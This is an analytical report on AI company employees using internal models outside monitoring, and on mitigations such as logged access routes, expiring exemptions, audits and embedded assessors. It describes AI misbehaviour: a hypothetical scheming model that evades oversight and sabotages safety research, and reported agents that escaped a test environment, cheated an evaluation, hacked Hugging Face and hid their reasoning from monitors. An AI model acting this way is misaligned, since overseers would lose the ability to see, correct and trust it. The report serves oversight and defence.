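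Saboteurs are harder to identify than the 97% figure can suggest. If a company has 2,000 employees, one of whom is planning sabotage, and 5% of the innocent employees also behave in a worrying way at some point, it has about 100 innocent suspects and one guilty one. Investigators also find it easier to recognise the earlier signs once they know what somebody did. The figures suggest that organisations often had information they could have followed up, but they don't justify treating unhappy staff as likely saboteurs.

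#### Vetting and loyalty

Bunn and Sagan wrote for managers of nuclear facilities and drew on cases from intelligence agencies, armies, banks and other organisations. They warn that organisations that select their staff carefully are especially prone to thinking that insider problems happen elsewhere. Managers in these organisations emphasise loyalty because it helps people work well together, and they come to believe their own message. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards assassinated her. Officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but she had refused because she feared for her political reputation. One of the two was a long-serving guard and a personal favourite of hers. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian facility where he had been a trusted employee for many years.

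Background checks are of limited help against employees who change after being hired or are coerced by criminals. In one database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts. People who know the security system are also well placed to avoid it. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, worked in counterintelligence and could search the bureau's database to see whether anyone was investigating him.

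AI companies also select their staff carefully, and many employees share a strong sense of purpose. The comparison with guards and counterintelligence officers applies most directly to the people who build, test and maintain monitoring, because they know which uses it covers and what it tends to miss. This is no reason to suspect them in particular, but their good character can't replace oversight of their work.

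#### Rule-breaking for a good cause

Some people in the nuclear and biological cases broke rules for a purpose they apparently thought good. There is hardly any evidence about such people at AI companies. During the wartime atomic bomb project, the physicist Richard Feynman opened colleagues' safes as pranks that exposed poor security, and was barred from certain facilities. Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into the control system of a nuclear power plant in Lithuania to draw attention to the plant's weak security and get a reward.

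The most serious example is the series of anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001, which killed five people. According to Bunn and Sagan, the best available evidence indicates that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior army scientist who worked on anthrax defences. They think he probably did not intend to kill anyone and mainly wanted to revive national interest in the threat. He also stood to gain professionally and financially, and they describe him as a sick man with warped judgment.

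Ivins is clearly not typical of people who study dangerous technology. His case is relevant because his sincere belief in a danger did not stop him from creating it, and may have been part of his motive. Checks for disloyalty or links to hostile groups would be unlikely to identify someone like him.

Bunn and Sagan chose their examples to illustrate mistakes, so we can't tell from them how often trusted staff betray an organisation. They acknowledge that serious insider threats may well be rare in nuclear security. They also quote a security expert's view that careless or complacent insiders are a bigger threat than malicious ones, but this is a professional judgement rather than a measurement.

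### Why a safety researcher might avoid a control

None of these studies included AI safety researchers, so applying the findings to them is inference. Some of the explanations fit better than others.

The comparison with other workplaces probably fits best where controls block legitimate work. A nurse whose patient has no readable wristband can't both follow the procedure and give the medicine on time. A researcher studying dangerous capabilities may be in the same position if a classifier stops an experiment halfway through, or if permission to use a helpful-only model runs out before the work is finished. The researcher has also learned that removing a safeguard can be entirely proper, and could fairly easily start treating other safeguards as obstacles too, including ones that nobody gave permission to remove.

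If the idea of a compliance budget is right, researchers will be tempted to skip controls that use up their time and patience, such as an approval that takes two days or a permission prompt that appears every few minutes. Background logging takes none of the user's time, so they would have little reason to avoid it for its own sake. Logs would more often go missing as a side effect, when someone switches to a faster or more flexible tool that isn't connected to the logging system.

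This distinction could help with interpreting incidents. An engineer who turned off a slow permission check had an obvious innocent reason. If someone went to some trouble to avoid a log that didn't hinder their work, convenience is a less likely explanation. Avoiding the log still doesn't prove bad intent, because the person may have been protecting user data or disliked being watched.

People may also work around controls because they trust their own competence, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the office studies, people invented precautions because they misunderstood the risks. One employee Adams and Sasse interviewed thought that a wife's maiden name made a safe password. AI safety researchers understand their models much better than that employee understood password cracking, and they will usually be right when they judge a session harmless. This could make the habit of skipping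 checks harder to break, since each correct judgement seems to confirm that the check was unnecessary. But the Dutch hospital study found no significant effect of experience, which is some reason not to rely too heavily on this explanation.

Copying may spread workarounds more easily in an AI company than in a hospital. A nurse who copies a colleague's shortcut has to learn and repeat it. Engineers share code, settings and written instructions for agents, so one of them can copy a setup that lacks a control without knowing it. Anthropic's deleted jobs involved old instructions of this kind, although the published accounts don't include how many people used them.

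Weak enforcement is harder to assess. Kirlappos and colleagues argue that when rule-breaking is widespread, an organisation can't realistically punish everyone, and sanctions it never uses don't deter people. Bunn and Sagan mention a guard at an American nuclear facility whom an inspector found asleep for more than half an hour. The incident did not count as serious because nobody was attacking at the time. An AI company with good logs can detect violations easily, but managers may hesitate to discipline a valued researcher whose shortcut caused no damage. Outsiders have almost no evidence about how often this happens.

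There is also a good argument that safety researchers would follow the rules more carefully than most people, because they know what monitoring is for and many of them have read transcripts of agents doing things nobody asked for. In Adams and Sasse's study, the construction workers whose firm faced visible threats were the most careful password users. Understanding a danger seems likely to make people more careful with controls that address it, but to have less effect on how they treat controls they consider badly designed. The research doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

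### How far the comparison goes

The percentages can't be applied to AI companies. A nurse has to pick up a scanner for every dose and can skip it each time, whereas an AI company can build logging into its standard tools so that staff comply without doing anything. The Dutch figure of 62.7% is therefore not a sign that most internal AI use escapes the company's controls, especially since OpenAI reported monitoring nearly all its coding traffic.

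The password study is from 1999 and the American hospital data are from before 2007, but their age matters less because the later Dutch and Norwegian studies also found many workarounds with newer systems. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative research, still lists interruptions and a poor fit between technology and clinical work as factors that undermine scanning. An explanation that holds for both office passwords and hospital scanners has a reasonable chance of holding for approval prompts in a software company.

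A nurse can't rewrite the scanner's software, but an engineer at an AI company may be able to build another way to run a model in an afternoon. This makes a badly designed control easier to avoid, but also easier to fix properly. The consequences also differ, since a skipped scan puts one patient or a few at risk, while an agent running without a permission check can take many actions and start other agents before the employee looks at the screen again.

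The evidence about malicious insiders is weaker than the evidence about workarounds, because case files contain only people who got caught. Suppose ten angry employees sabotage their companies' systems and ten contented employees quietly copy files. If investigators catch nine of the saboteurs and one of the copiers, 90% of the people in the case files will be angry, although only half of the offenders were. The Carnegie Mellon figures could contain this bias, since people tend to notice sabotage. The figures are a poor guide to someone who uses an unguarded model for a few conversations and damages nothing.

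Bunn and Sagan face the same difficulty with nuclear theft. Insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other cases, nobody noticed that the material was missing, so Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders were responsible for those too. The inference is sensible, but it relies on the lack of an alarm as evidence of who stole the material.

None of these researchers worked inside an AI developer, so they can't say how often its staff work around controls or why they most often do it. A company that wanted to find out would probably already have much of the data it needed, such as how long approvals take, how many exemptions are still in place after their projects ended, and what reasons staff give when they override a block.

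## What harm could follow, and how far experts agree

In the known cases, staff use of models outside company controls led to deleted jobs, unfiltered conversations and break-ins at a few outside organisations. Researchers worry most about much larger harms, but no public case shows any of these happening. The arguments for expecting them therefore depend on premises, some far better supported than others.

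*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, groups the feared outcomes into sabotage of the company's AI research, direct misuse such as work on weapons or cyberattacks, and theft of model weights. A person or a model could cause any of these, but would need the means, a motive and an opportunity. A monitoring gap provides only the opportunity, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe from such a gap has to explain where the means and motive would come from.

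### An employee with an unguarded model

The simplest argument is about one dishonest employee, and it has four premises:

1. The internal model can help with something seriously harmful that the employee couldn't do with public tools.
2. The model will comply, because it is helpful-only or someone has removed its safeguards.
3. At least one person with access wants to cause harm, or gives in to someone who does.
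4. The company doesn't notice in time.

The first premise depends on how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend judging internal use by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with public systems. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A helpful-only model can add risk even if it is no more capable than the public version, because it answers requests the public version would refuse. But its abilities still limit the harm it can do. The helpful-only version of Opus 5, for example, fell well short of running an influence campaign by itself. Delaney and colleagues expect that as models improve, safety arguments based on what a model can't do will weaken fastest.

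An employee may also be able to change how the model behaves. Stix and colleagues point out that someone who controls a model's standing instructions could tell it to always act in that person's interest. Some companies may let staff train their own variants of a base model. These variants are hard to track, and an honest employee might use one without checking it, not knowing that someone else had tampered with it.

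The third premise has the least evidence from AI companies, since no public account establishes that an employee used a model with intent to cause harm. Stix and colleagues mention the "rogue employee" only in a footnote and place the threat outside their report's scope. Their scenario of human misuse involves much more senior people.

### A small group with the best model

Stix and colleagues describe three groups that might have access to a new internal model: the whole company, selected teams, or a few leaders. Restricting access means fewer people could misuse the model, but also that fewer might notice someone else misusing it.

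Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model. The group may plan from the start to use it for their own ends, or may begin harmlessly and drift into doing so. The model writes persuasive material for them, finds people's psychological weaknesses and plans complicated schemes. Corporate abuse usually requires other people's help and leaves a paper trail, but this group needs few helpers. Stix and colleagues think such a group could eventually challenge an elected government, gradually or in a coup.

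The group would need a large lead that outsiders couldn't see. Stix and colleagues describe how AI that does AI research could produce this lead. They start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so the same result takes a third of the computing power a year later. They then suppose that using AI to do the research raises the yearly gain to ninefold. At that rate, efficiency triples in six months (9^0.5 = 3), so the company would make a normal year's progress in half the time.

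This would double the rate of progress, not triple it as they say, because a ninefold gain is two years of threefold gains. Tripling the rate would give a 27-fold gain in a year and fit a year's progress into four months. The calculation also assumes a constant rate. An "intelligence explosion", in which each system speeds up work on the next and progress keeps accelerating, requires a further premise that many AI researchers reject. If it did happen through better software alone, outsiders would see no sudden construction of data centres to alert them.

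People who seize power have always needed the help of others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems able to do those jobs would remove this check. They describe three ways insiders could exploit this: leaders could build an AI workforce that is openly loyal to them, someone could build a secret loyalty into a model that others come to trust, or a small group could keep the most useful capabilities for itself.

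A secret loyalty is the danger most closely tied to gaps in a company's controls, because someone has to put it into the model and hide the work. *AI Integrity* (2026) says that severe legal penalties deter some insiders, but that legitimate access and detailed knowledge of the system make an attack more feasible for those who are motivated. It recommends particular scrutiny of executives, who may face unusual temptation after a sudden breakthrough, and cites Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as warnings about power without accountability. Those cases are good evidence that executives sometimes deceive regulators or investors for years, but weak evidence about coups, which are a different crime with different risks for those involved.

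Ordinary monitoring may do little against this group, since an executive may have authority over the people who grant exemptions and read the alerts. But a secret lead inside a company is still far from control of a state. Getting there would require either a government that already depends on the company's systems or a model so far ahead that the government's own forces and institutions can't respond. The argument about a single dishonest employee requires neither, so it is easier to believe, although the harm would probably be smaller.

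### A misaligned model that nobody is watching

A model could also cause harm even when every employee is honest. Stix and colleagues are mainly concerned about scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They imagine a company that gives a model the broad task of improving AI research. The model does well at first, perhaps cutting the cost of training by two thirds, so the company gives it more computing power and freedom.

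Ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change the model's objective then slow it down, so it starts to work around them. Each success reinforces the habit, until acquiring resources and avoiding oversight become goals in themselves. By this stage the model may be helping to build its successor. It could influence that successor's goals, or sabotage the safety research that would reveal the problem.

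For this to happen, the model has to acquire such goals, hide them well enough, and have permissions broad enough to act on them. The condition about permissions is the easiest to accept, because internal agents already write code and start training runs, and companies expect to delegate more. Lermen (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a 60% chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of that year. Lermen cautions that both men work for companies selling the technology.

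The premise about goals is more speculative. The theoretical case is that almost any long project goes better with more resources and without interruption, so a model trained to finish long projects might learn to seek resources and avoid interruption. By 2025 researchers had also seen some incompetent scheming by models in controlled tests. We can't tell from either the theory or the tests how often a model would behave this way in ordinary work.

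In Apollo's scenario, the model stays hidden through its own skill, even though nobody skips a monitor or works without logs. When staff use goes unrecorded, a model could go unnoticed even if it is bad at deception or isn't trying to deceive anyone, because there is no record to read. There was no such record for Anthropic's agent that deleted the jobs, whatever it was trying to do.

Some incidents from 2026 resemble parts of the scenario. *'We can't trust them completely'*, a Fortune article (Gioino, 2026), reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been passing notes to one another for months. OpenAI had intentionally left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. This is good evidence that agents can coordinate for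 a long time unnoticed, but much weaker evidence that a model would try to control the company that made it, since these agents were trying to do well on a test. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and found that Claude had not copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape in any of them.

Researchers agree more about the importance of automated AI research than about what it will lead to. Lermen cites interviews by Field and colleagues (2026) with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom singled out automated AI research as a risk. But the interviews were about automation, so they don't show how much those researchers worry about staff who work outside a company's controls. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that there has been little analysis of how the specific risks arise or how to reduce them, and that nobody has settled what counts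 as meaningful human approval.

### Safety evidence from an unrepresentative sample

Unrecorded use can also do harm by misleading the company about its own models. This could happen if the company judges its models partly by watching staff use them, unrecorded use differs from recorded use, and the company doesn't fully correct for the difference. It may then give the next model permissions that the evidence doesn't justify.

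The first premise is well supported. In February 2026 Anthropic listed informal monitoring during ordinary internal use among its safeguards, alongside its automated systems. Stix and colleagues suggest that developers may discover many of a model's abilities and faults by using it at work, before testing for them. If part of that work leaves no record, the company loses some of what it would have learned.

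There is also reason to think that unmonitored use differs from monitored use. The known gaps have involved user data, experimental agents, outside test environments and a sensitive cluster, which are not a random sample of office work. Suppose agents misbehave in one of every 5,000 monitored sessions, and the company monitors 95,000 sessions and finds all 19 incidents. Another 5,000 sessions, on unfamiliar tools with wider permissions, go unmonitored, and agents misbehave in one of every 100, adding 50 incidents. The true rate across the company is then about one in 1,450, roughly three and a half times the rate in its records, even though the monitor made no mistakes.

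The third premise is harder for outsiders to assess. A careful company can allow for what it hasn't seen, as Anthropic did in August when it raised its rating for misalignment risk, but it has to know roughly what is missing to decide how much to allow. Casar's office wanted the same information when it asked what Anthropic's review of its test runs had covered.

Complete records can mislead too. Delaney and colleagues mention at least two separate incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own chains of thought, affecting Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such training can teach a model to write more acceptable reasoning without changing what it does, and Anthropic was uncertain how far it had affected Mythos Preview. thezvi found in the August report that Anthropic had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Better logging can't solve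 this, because the log would still record reasoning that the model had learned to make more acceptable.

This argument about evidence is less dramatic than the others but better supported. It doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest or on a model having hidden goals, and companies have already found model use that their earlier assessments left out. The size of the harm is uncertain, though, because a company can be wrong about its evidence and still have a safe model.

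### What former staff, current staff and outsiders have said

Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI and, according to ControlAI's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Warns AI Companies Will Lose Control of AI*, led its evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Nolan (2025) reported his departure for Fortune in late January 2025, in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*. Adler published an essay on internal monitoring in his newsletter on 4 April and later posted it elsewhere as *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*.

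Adler advised assuming that a company couldn't see all the ways staff were using its models unless it specifically said otherwise. He compared AI companies with biology laboratories, where a lapse can release something that nobody can get back, and contrasted them with a carmaker testing a prototype on its own campus. He argued for monitoring even where a company fully trusts its employees, because the model itself might misbehave.

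Adler would have known from experience how OpenAI tested models, but he based his claim about monitoring on a "review of public materials" and applied it to several companies. His claim is therefore about what outsiders should assume when companies disclose nothing. Assuming the worst was a sensible default in April 2025, when companies had published very little. OpenAI and Anthropic have since given figures for some of their internal use, so by Adler's rule readers no longer have to assume the worst about that use. The rule still applies to OpenAI's use outside coding, until the company describes its monitoring there, and to developers that have published no figures.

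Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in Washington on 29 September 2026 that models inside AI companies had not necessarily had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought that running models with cyber safeguards off might have contributed to some recent incidents, but he didn't name any. He also suggested that the tests companies publish before releasing a model may not represent how the companies have actually used it. Gioino published Chan's remarks on 2 October.

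Chan and Manning don't work at these companies, though they had just written a paper with Pachocki, Clark and others on whether automated AI research could cause an intelligence explosion. The co-authorship suggests that senior people take Chan and Manning's work seriously, but it doesn't mean those people endorsed the remarks at the briefing. Gioino also notes that the paper is about a future risk. The companies' accounts support Chan on the hacking tests, where both companies had switched off some safeguards, though Anthropic's models had kept their safety training. The accounts don't show that safeguards are usually missing when staff use models for everyday work.

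Current employees are best placed to know about internal use, but they rarely speak on the record. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from November, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some researchers had seen the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. There was also debate about whether to keep new frontier models for internal use only.

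Some of these people had direct knowledge of the models, so their testimony about containment is stronger than an outsider's inference. But readers can't tell how many sources supported each claim or which company they were describing, and alarmed people have more reason to call a journalist. None of the sources is reported as saying that colleagues work without logs or avoid controls. Their accounts still matter here because if a company keeps its strongest models private as too dangerous to release, its employees become the only users and it depends more on its internal controls. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Adler would presumably agree, so the harder disagreement is about how much monitoring is enough.

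### Reasons to worry less, and the costs of strict monitoring

The risk is reduced because far fewer people can use an unguarded internal model than a public one, and companies vet those who can. If each person with access had a one in 10,000 chance each year of attempting serious misuse, a company with 2,000 such people would have about an 18% annual chance of at least one attempt, and a team of 20 would have about a 0.2% chance. But Delaney and colleagues warn that even excellent vetting can't eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch. A small team may also have the most capable model and the fewest colleagues watching. The disagreement is largely about how much damage one person can do without other people's help. Vetting and small numbers are strong protection if serious harm still takes a large group, but much weaker if a model can replace most of that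 group.

People also review much of the work, including code changes and suspicious transcripts. In GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, however, the human reviewers examine only what a monitoring model has already flagged, so they add no protection in sessions the monitor never received. Stix and colleagues expected AI to write code faster than people could comfortably review it. A more basic limit is that human review can only catch harm that has to pass through it, as sabotaged code does. An employee who wants advice on a weapon can read the model's answer without anyone reviewing it.

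The strongest reassurance about misaligned models is that companies think current ones are unlikely to exploit gaps in monitoring. Even after the hacking incidents, as The Next Web reported, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating. This judgement deserves weight because Anthropic has tested its models more closely than any outsider could. But a reckless model can do damage without looking for a gap, and evidence about today's model may not apply to the next one. Delaney and colleagues also note that motives are hard to measure when models sometimes pretend to be aligned. The disagreement is over whether good behaviour in monitored sessions and tests predicts behaviour elsewhere. The companies' judgement also gives no reassurance about malicious employees, who may want a perfectly obedient model.

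Strict monitoring has drawbacks, which often fall on safety researchers. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) says that systems able to withstand attacks by insiders are cumbersome to work with, so companies may leave themselves exposed at the highest levels of clearance. A researcher who needs three approvals to question a helpful-only model will run fewer experiments and may learn about a dangerous capability later than necessary. Research on workarounds also suggests that some staff would get around tighter controls, leaving the company with less information than before.

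Some controls interrupt staff more than others. Background logging rarely interrupts anyone, so a company could record nearly everything and use blocking and approval steps only for actions it can't reverse. This depends on the logging also working with the unusual tools researchers build.

Logging intrudes on staff because people use models to draft awkward messages, ask about their health and think aloud about their managers. Delaney and colleagues limit even their proposed statistics on flagged employees to what employment and privacy law allows. A complete log would also be valuable to a thief. These are good reasons to restrict who can open the records and how long the company keeps them, but weaker reasons to keep no records.

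Who controls the log of model use matters as much as what it contains. An employee who suspects managers of hiding a safety problem may want to use a model to examine the evidence. If those managers can freely read the session, they will learn of the employee's suspicions before anyone else does. More monitoring of ordinary staff could then make it easier for an executive to abuse a powerful model, because the people most likely to object would know the executive could watch them.

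## Measures inside companies and checks by outsiders

Most measures that companies and researchers have proposed would work best against accidents and shortcuts, less well against a skilled employee who means harm, and least well against an executive who can override them. There is no known published trial of these measures inside an AI company, so the evidence comes mainly from known incidents and other industries.

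### One route to every model

A company can have staff reach every model, including unreleased checkpoints, through a single internal service. The service identifies the person or agent making each request, applies the safeguards for that model and logs the request before passing it on. Logging stays on unless somebody has approved an exception, so new tools and agents started by other agents are logged automatically.

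Requiring staff to use models through a single logged service mainly prevents unnoticed gaps. It also makes some workarounds harmless, because an engineer who switches to a faster tool is still using the logged service. It might have prevented the deletion of jobs at Anthropic, because the service could have applied permission checks regardless of the old instructions. OpenAI's unmonitored coding traffic would shrink if custom and local setups had to use the same service.

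A single route also means that one wrong setting can turn off both the blocking and the recording of flags, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms. It is safer to control the two separately, so that turning off the filters for a researcher who needs an unfiltered model doesn't also turn off the recording. The service costs money to build, adds a little delay to each request and can halt everyone's work when it fails. It is also poorly suited to some research, since people who study a model's internal workings may need to handle the weights directly. The company then has to record their activity on the machines themselves.

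On 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced wider offline monitoring and said it was also building controls into the internal system that runs models for staff. These were meant to stop employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations". Deliberately avoiding the controls is a separate security problem. The company's security standard excluded sophisticated insiders, and the announcement did not mention any change to that exclusion.

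### Exemptions that expire

Researchers will still need exemptions. A good approval records who has the exemption, for which task and model, which control is missing, what replaces it and when the permission ends. The end date is easy to neglect. Suppose a company approves ten exemptions a month and researchers need each one for a month. Without end dates, 120 are open after a year, though researchers need only about ten of them. If every exemption expires after 90 days, about 30 are open at any time, few enough for one person to review in an afternoon.

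Stix and colleagues proposed a more elaborate system in 2025. Before staff used a new model, a technical team would test it and report to an oversight board. The board would preferably consist of outside experts, who have fewer conflicts of interest than employees. It would decide whether staff could use the model, then write a policy on who could use it and for what. The policy might give security researchers full access and sales staff none. Users would first complete training and, like customers, accept terms of use. Their access could expire automatically, and the board would audit permissions regularly, especially after a near miss or the discovery of a new ability in the model.

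These rules keep authorised exemptions from becoming gaps in the controls, and they reduce the number of people who could misuse a model. Stix and colleagues adapted them from computer security and from industries that handle dangerous germs and chemicals, and called the result a first prototype. A board that approves every new model could delay work the company wants to start within days. A researcher whose permission runs out halfway through an experiment also has a reason to find another way to finish it. A short automatic extension, with logging left on, would remove most of that temptation.

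Anthropic has reduced standing access, which lets an account into a system at any time without a new request. The reduction covered human and automated accounts on systems that hold model weights or customer data. It was part of a security effort that began in April 2026, before the company knew about its hacking incidents. Anthropic also retired old infrastructure configurations, temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. These measures took substantial resources, but their benefit is harder to judge because Anthropic didn't publish how many accounts had standing access before or afterwards.

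### A second person

Requiring a second person's approval mainly guards against an employee misusing access alone. It also makes an employee in a hurry stop and explain. Anthropic already required it for access to model weights. Stix and colleagues suggested borrowing from the dual controls on nuclear weapons and from computer systems that need several people to authorise an action. A company could also require a second approval before anyone turns off logging, opens a helpful-only model or renews an exemption.

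The protection depends on how carefully the second person checks each request. Improper requests that approvers miss still go through, although a dishonest employee has had to put a false explanation in writing. People who approve hundreds of proper requests may also stop reading them closely. Anthropic had a related problem with the environments it uses to train models. Its automated monitors flagged some as flawed, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Approvers usually have less to go on than those reviewers did, because they see only a colleague's explanation and no specific warning.

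Each approval takes two people's time, so the rule makes sense for a few consequential steps but would be impractical for every prompt. The approver must also be able to refuse, which is hard for an engineer when the request comes from the chief executive. For senior managers, the second person would have to answer to the board or to somebody outside the company.

### Helpful-only models and quick approval

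A company can keep helpful-only models on a separate service with a short list of users, full logging, and no connection to the internet or company code unless an experiment needs one. This makes an authorised exemption safer and gives a malicious employee fewer opportunities. Stix and colleagues added that no employee should be able to run large, unmonitored fine-tuning (further training that changes how a model behaves). Without that rule, a company couldn't be sure that its list of unrestricted models was complete.

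After the hacking incidents, Anthropic adopted similar rules for cyber tests of unreleased models with reduced safeguards, both internally and at its partners. By default the test environment has no internet access, and testers check its configuration before every evaluation. A monitor checks the model's actions against the permitted scope, and if the model exceeds it, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

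Anthropic also searched transcripts of its own recent evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox software to reach forbidden outside systems, but it found various incorrect settings that models had used. None led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. Since one search found several incorrect settings, checking them before every run seems worthwhile. However, isolating models from outside systems makes some tests less realistic, and a few tests can't run without internet access.

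Restrictions like these can push researchers to work outside the company's controls unless the approved route is the easiest one. In other workplaces, the controls people got around were mostly ones that delayed legitimate work. A company could answer routine requests within an hour and keep an approved environment ready with the tools researchers usually want. Researchers would then gain nothing by building a private setup, and they would have to maintain it themselves.

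Quick approval is the most direct remedy when staff bypass controls for convenience, but it does not stop thieves and may help them. It also requires people who can judge a technical request at short notice. Fast decisions are safer when the request is narrow, such as access to one model for one project for two weeks.

### Searching for unlogged use

Even with one official route, a company needs to check whether people and agents use it. It can compare its log with computing records, and it can have staff start harmless test sessions from different tools to see whether the sessions appear in the log. If 3% of a company's tools aren't connected to the log, testing 50 randomly chosen tools has about a 78% chance of finding at least one that isn't connected.

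Test sessions only work for tools that the company knows about. To find the others, the company could ask staff what they have built and promise not to punish anyone for answering. Honest engineers would probably report scripts they had forgotten about, but the promise gives staff who are hiding a tool no reason to answer.

These searches are the best way to find unnoticed gaps, and they sometimes expose deliberate evasion after it has happened. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), METR noted that developers differed in how thoroughly they tracked internal computing. A company with poor computing records has little to compare its logs with. Anthropic's security effort included closer monitoring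 of its own machines, which should help. The searches take engineering time, produce false alarms and add to the information a company holds about its staff.

### Staff privacy and whistleblowers

The main way to limit the intrusion on staff is to record their sessions but restrict when people can read the records. Software can check every session, while people open only the flagged ones, for a stated reason and with a second person's agreement. The system should also log who opened which session. Telling staff what the company records, who can read it and for how long would take very little effort and spare them from guessing.

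Deleting logs after a month protects staff privacy and leaves less for a thief to steal, but it limits how far back a later search can go. A company could compromise by keeping the full text for a limited time and a thinner record for longer, listing only who used which model, when and how much. Once the full text was deleted, the thinner record would still help staff find a gap and estimate its size, but it would not show what people had asked for.

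Better privacy protection can also increase monitoring coverage. A monitor with adequate protections for user data would have removed one reason for the opt-outs that Anthropic allowed in 2025. Little research appears to have been published on how AI company staff regard such monitoring, or on how often they avoid it for privacy reasons.

Monitoring can also deter whistleblowers. Stix and colleagues proposed an anonymous reporting platform run by an independent third party, which would pass reports to the oversight board and, if necessary, to government agencies. Companies would prohibit retaliation, including demotion, reassignment and harassment, and set penalties for it. But anonymity protects an employee much less if managers can read the sessions in which the employee examined the evidence.

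A company could bar managers from opening their own staff's sessions and have someone outside the managers' chain of command handle requests to see them. Employees who trusted this arrangement would have less reason to work off the record when they think their purpose is good. It is not known whether this would work.

Charnock and colleagues expect that if outside assessors work in a company's offices, employees may tell them about concerns they haven't raised with management. But staff may also censor themselves, or move sensitive discussions to channels that the assessors can't see. Giving assessors access to internal message channels also creates a privacy problem, because those channels mix safety matters with personal information.

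### Internal audit

People who run a control are poorly placed to judge whether it works. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving that task to a separate team. A chief audit executive would lead the team and report to the board, and the auditors' pay would not depend on model development or releases. Banks and listed companies have had such teams for decades.

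The audits most relevant to staff use cover the systems around a model. Auditors would test whether, in normal operation, logging captures the right interactions, monitoring produces alerts that people can act on, and staff can contain an incident. They would also examine access to unreleased models. Much of this is ordinary computer auditing, so it needs fewer scarce AI specialists than an audit of a model's abilities. The findings also stay accurate for longer, because a company changes its logging system less often than its models.

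Auditors can learn what a company intends from its written policies, but they need interviews, incident records and the logs to find out what staff do. Gomez and colleagues note that auditors can use such evidence to learn how teams adapt or bypass controls under pressure, so an audit could uncover workarounds and outdated exemptions as well as technical gaps. They give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies but failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers exploited in 2017.

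Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Employees know the systems and can examine sensitive material without taking it elsewhere, but outsiders may doubt that they are impartial. A fully external firm looks more independent, but it knows the company less well and may also sell it consulting services.

Annual audits are standard in other industries but probably too slow here, since a company can change models and teams several times a year. More frequent audits take safety staff away from their work. Automated checks could monitor the logging system continuously with less disruption, but someone has to verify that the checks work. An audit also can't make a board act on the findings, which matters more than the quality of the audit if the executives who control the company are the problem.

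### What embedded assessors would examine

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get much the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as an employee has, usually while working in its offices. Inspectors already work this way in banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and whether the models are aligned.

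Assessors would first establish how much of the consequential work the monitors cover. This work includes evaluations, the activity of agents started by other agents, and work on sensitive data or model weights. They would inspect the coverage figures, the exemptions, and the rules that send some work to weaker monitors. They could also run test activity through the live system. They would then measure how reliably the monitors flag harm and whether a person sees the flags in time. They would also check whether agents have permission to use more tools, data or computing power than their tasks require, and how staff approve increases.

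Charnock and colleagues want assessors to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. A named senior employee would oversee the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. This arrangement is much more demanding than a review of a company's own written account.

Early assessments have found gaps in monitoring coverage. METR's March 2026 pilot at Anthropic found that some kinds of agent work had not been reaching the monitor, and Anthropic fixed one of these faults within a day. At OpenAI, the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the cyber evaluations that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The company's 99.9% figure for coding traffic may have been accurate, but monitoring that traffic gave no protection during these evaluations. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements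 to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated that incident together and estimated that around 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts for technical reasons. Their visit took six days instead of the planned two, and their AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost roughly $400,000 in model use. Nobody could examine all of a company's internal use in this much detail.

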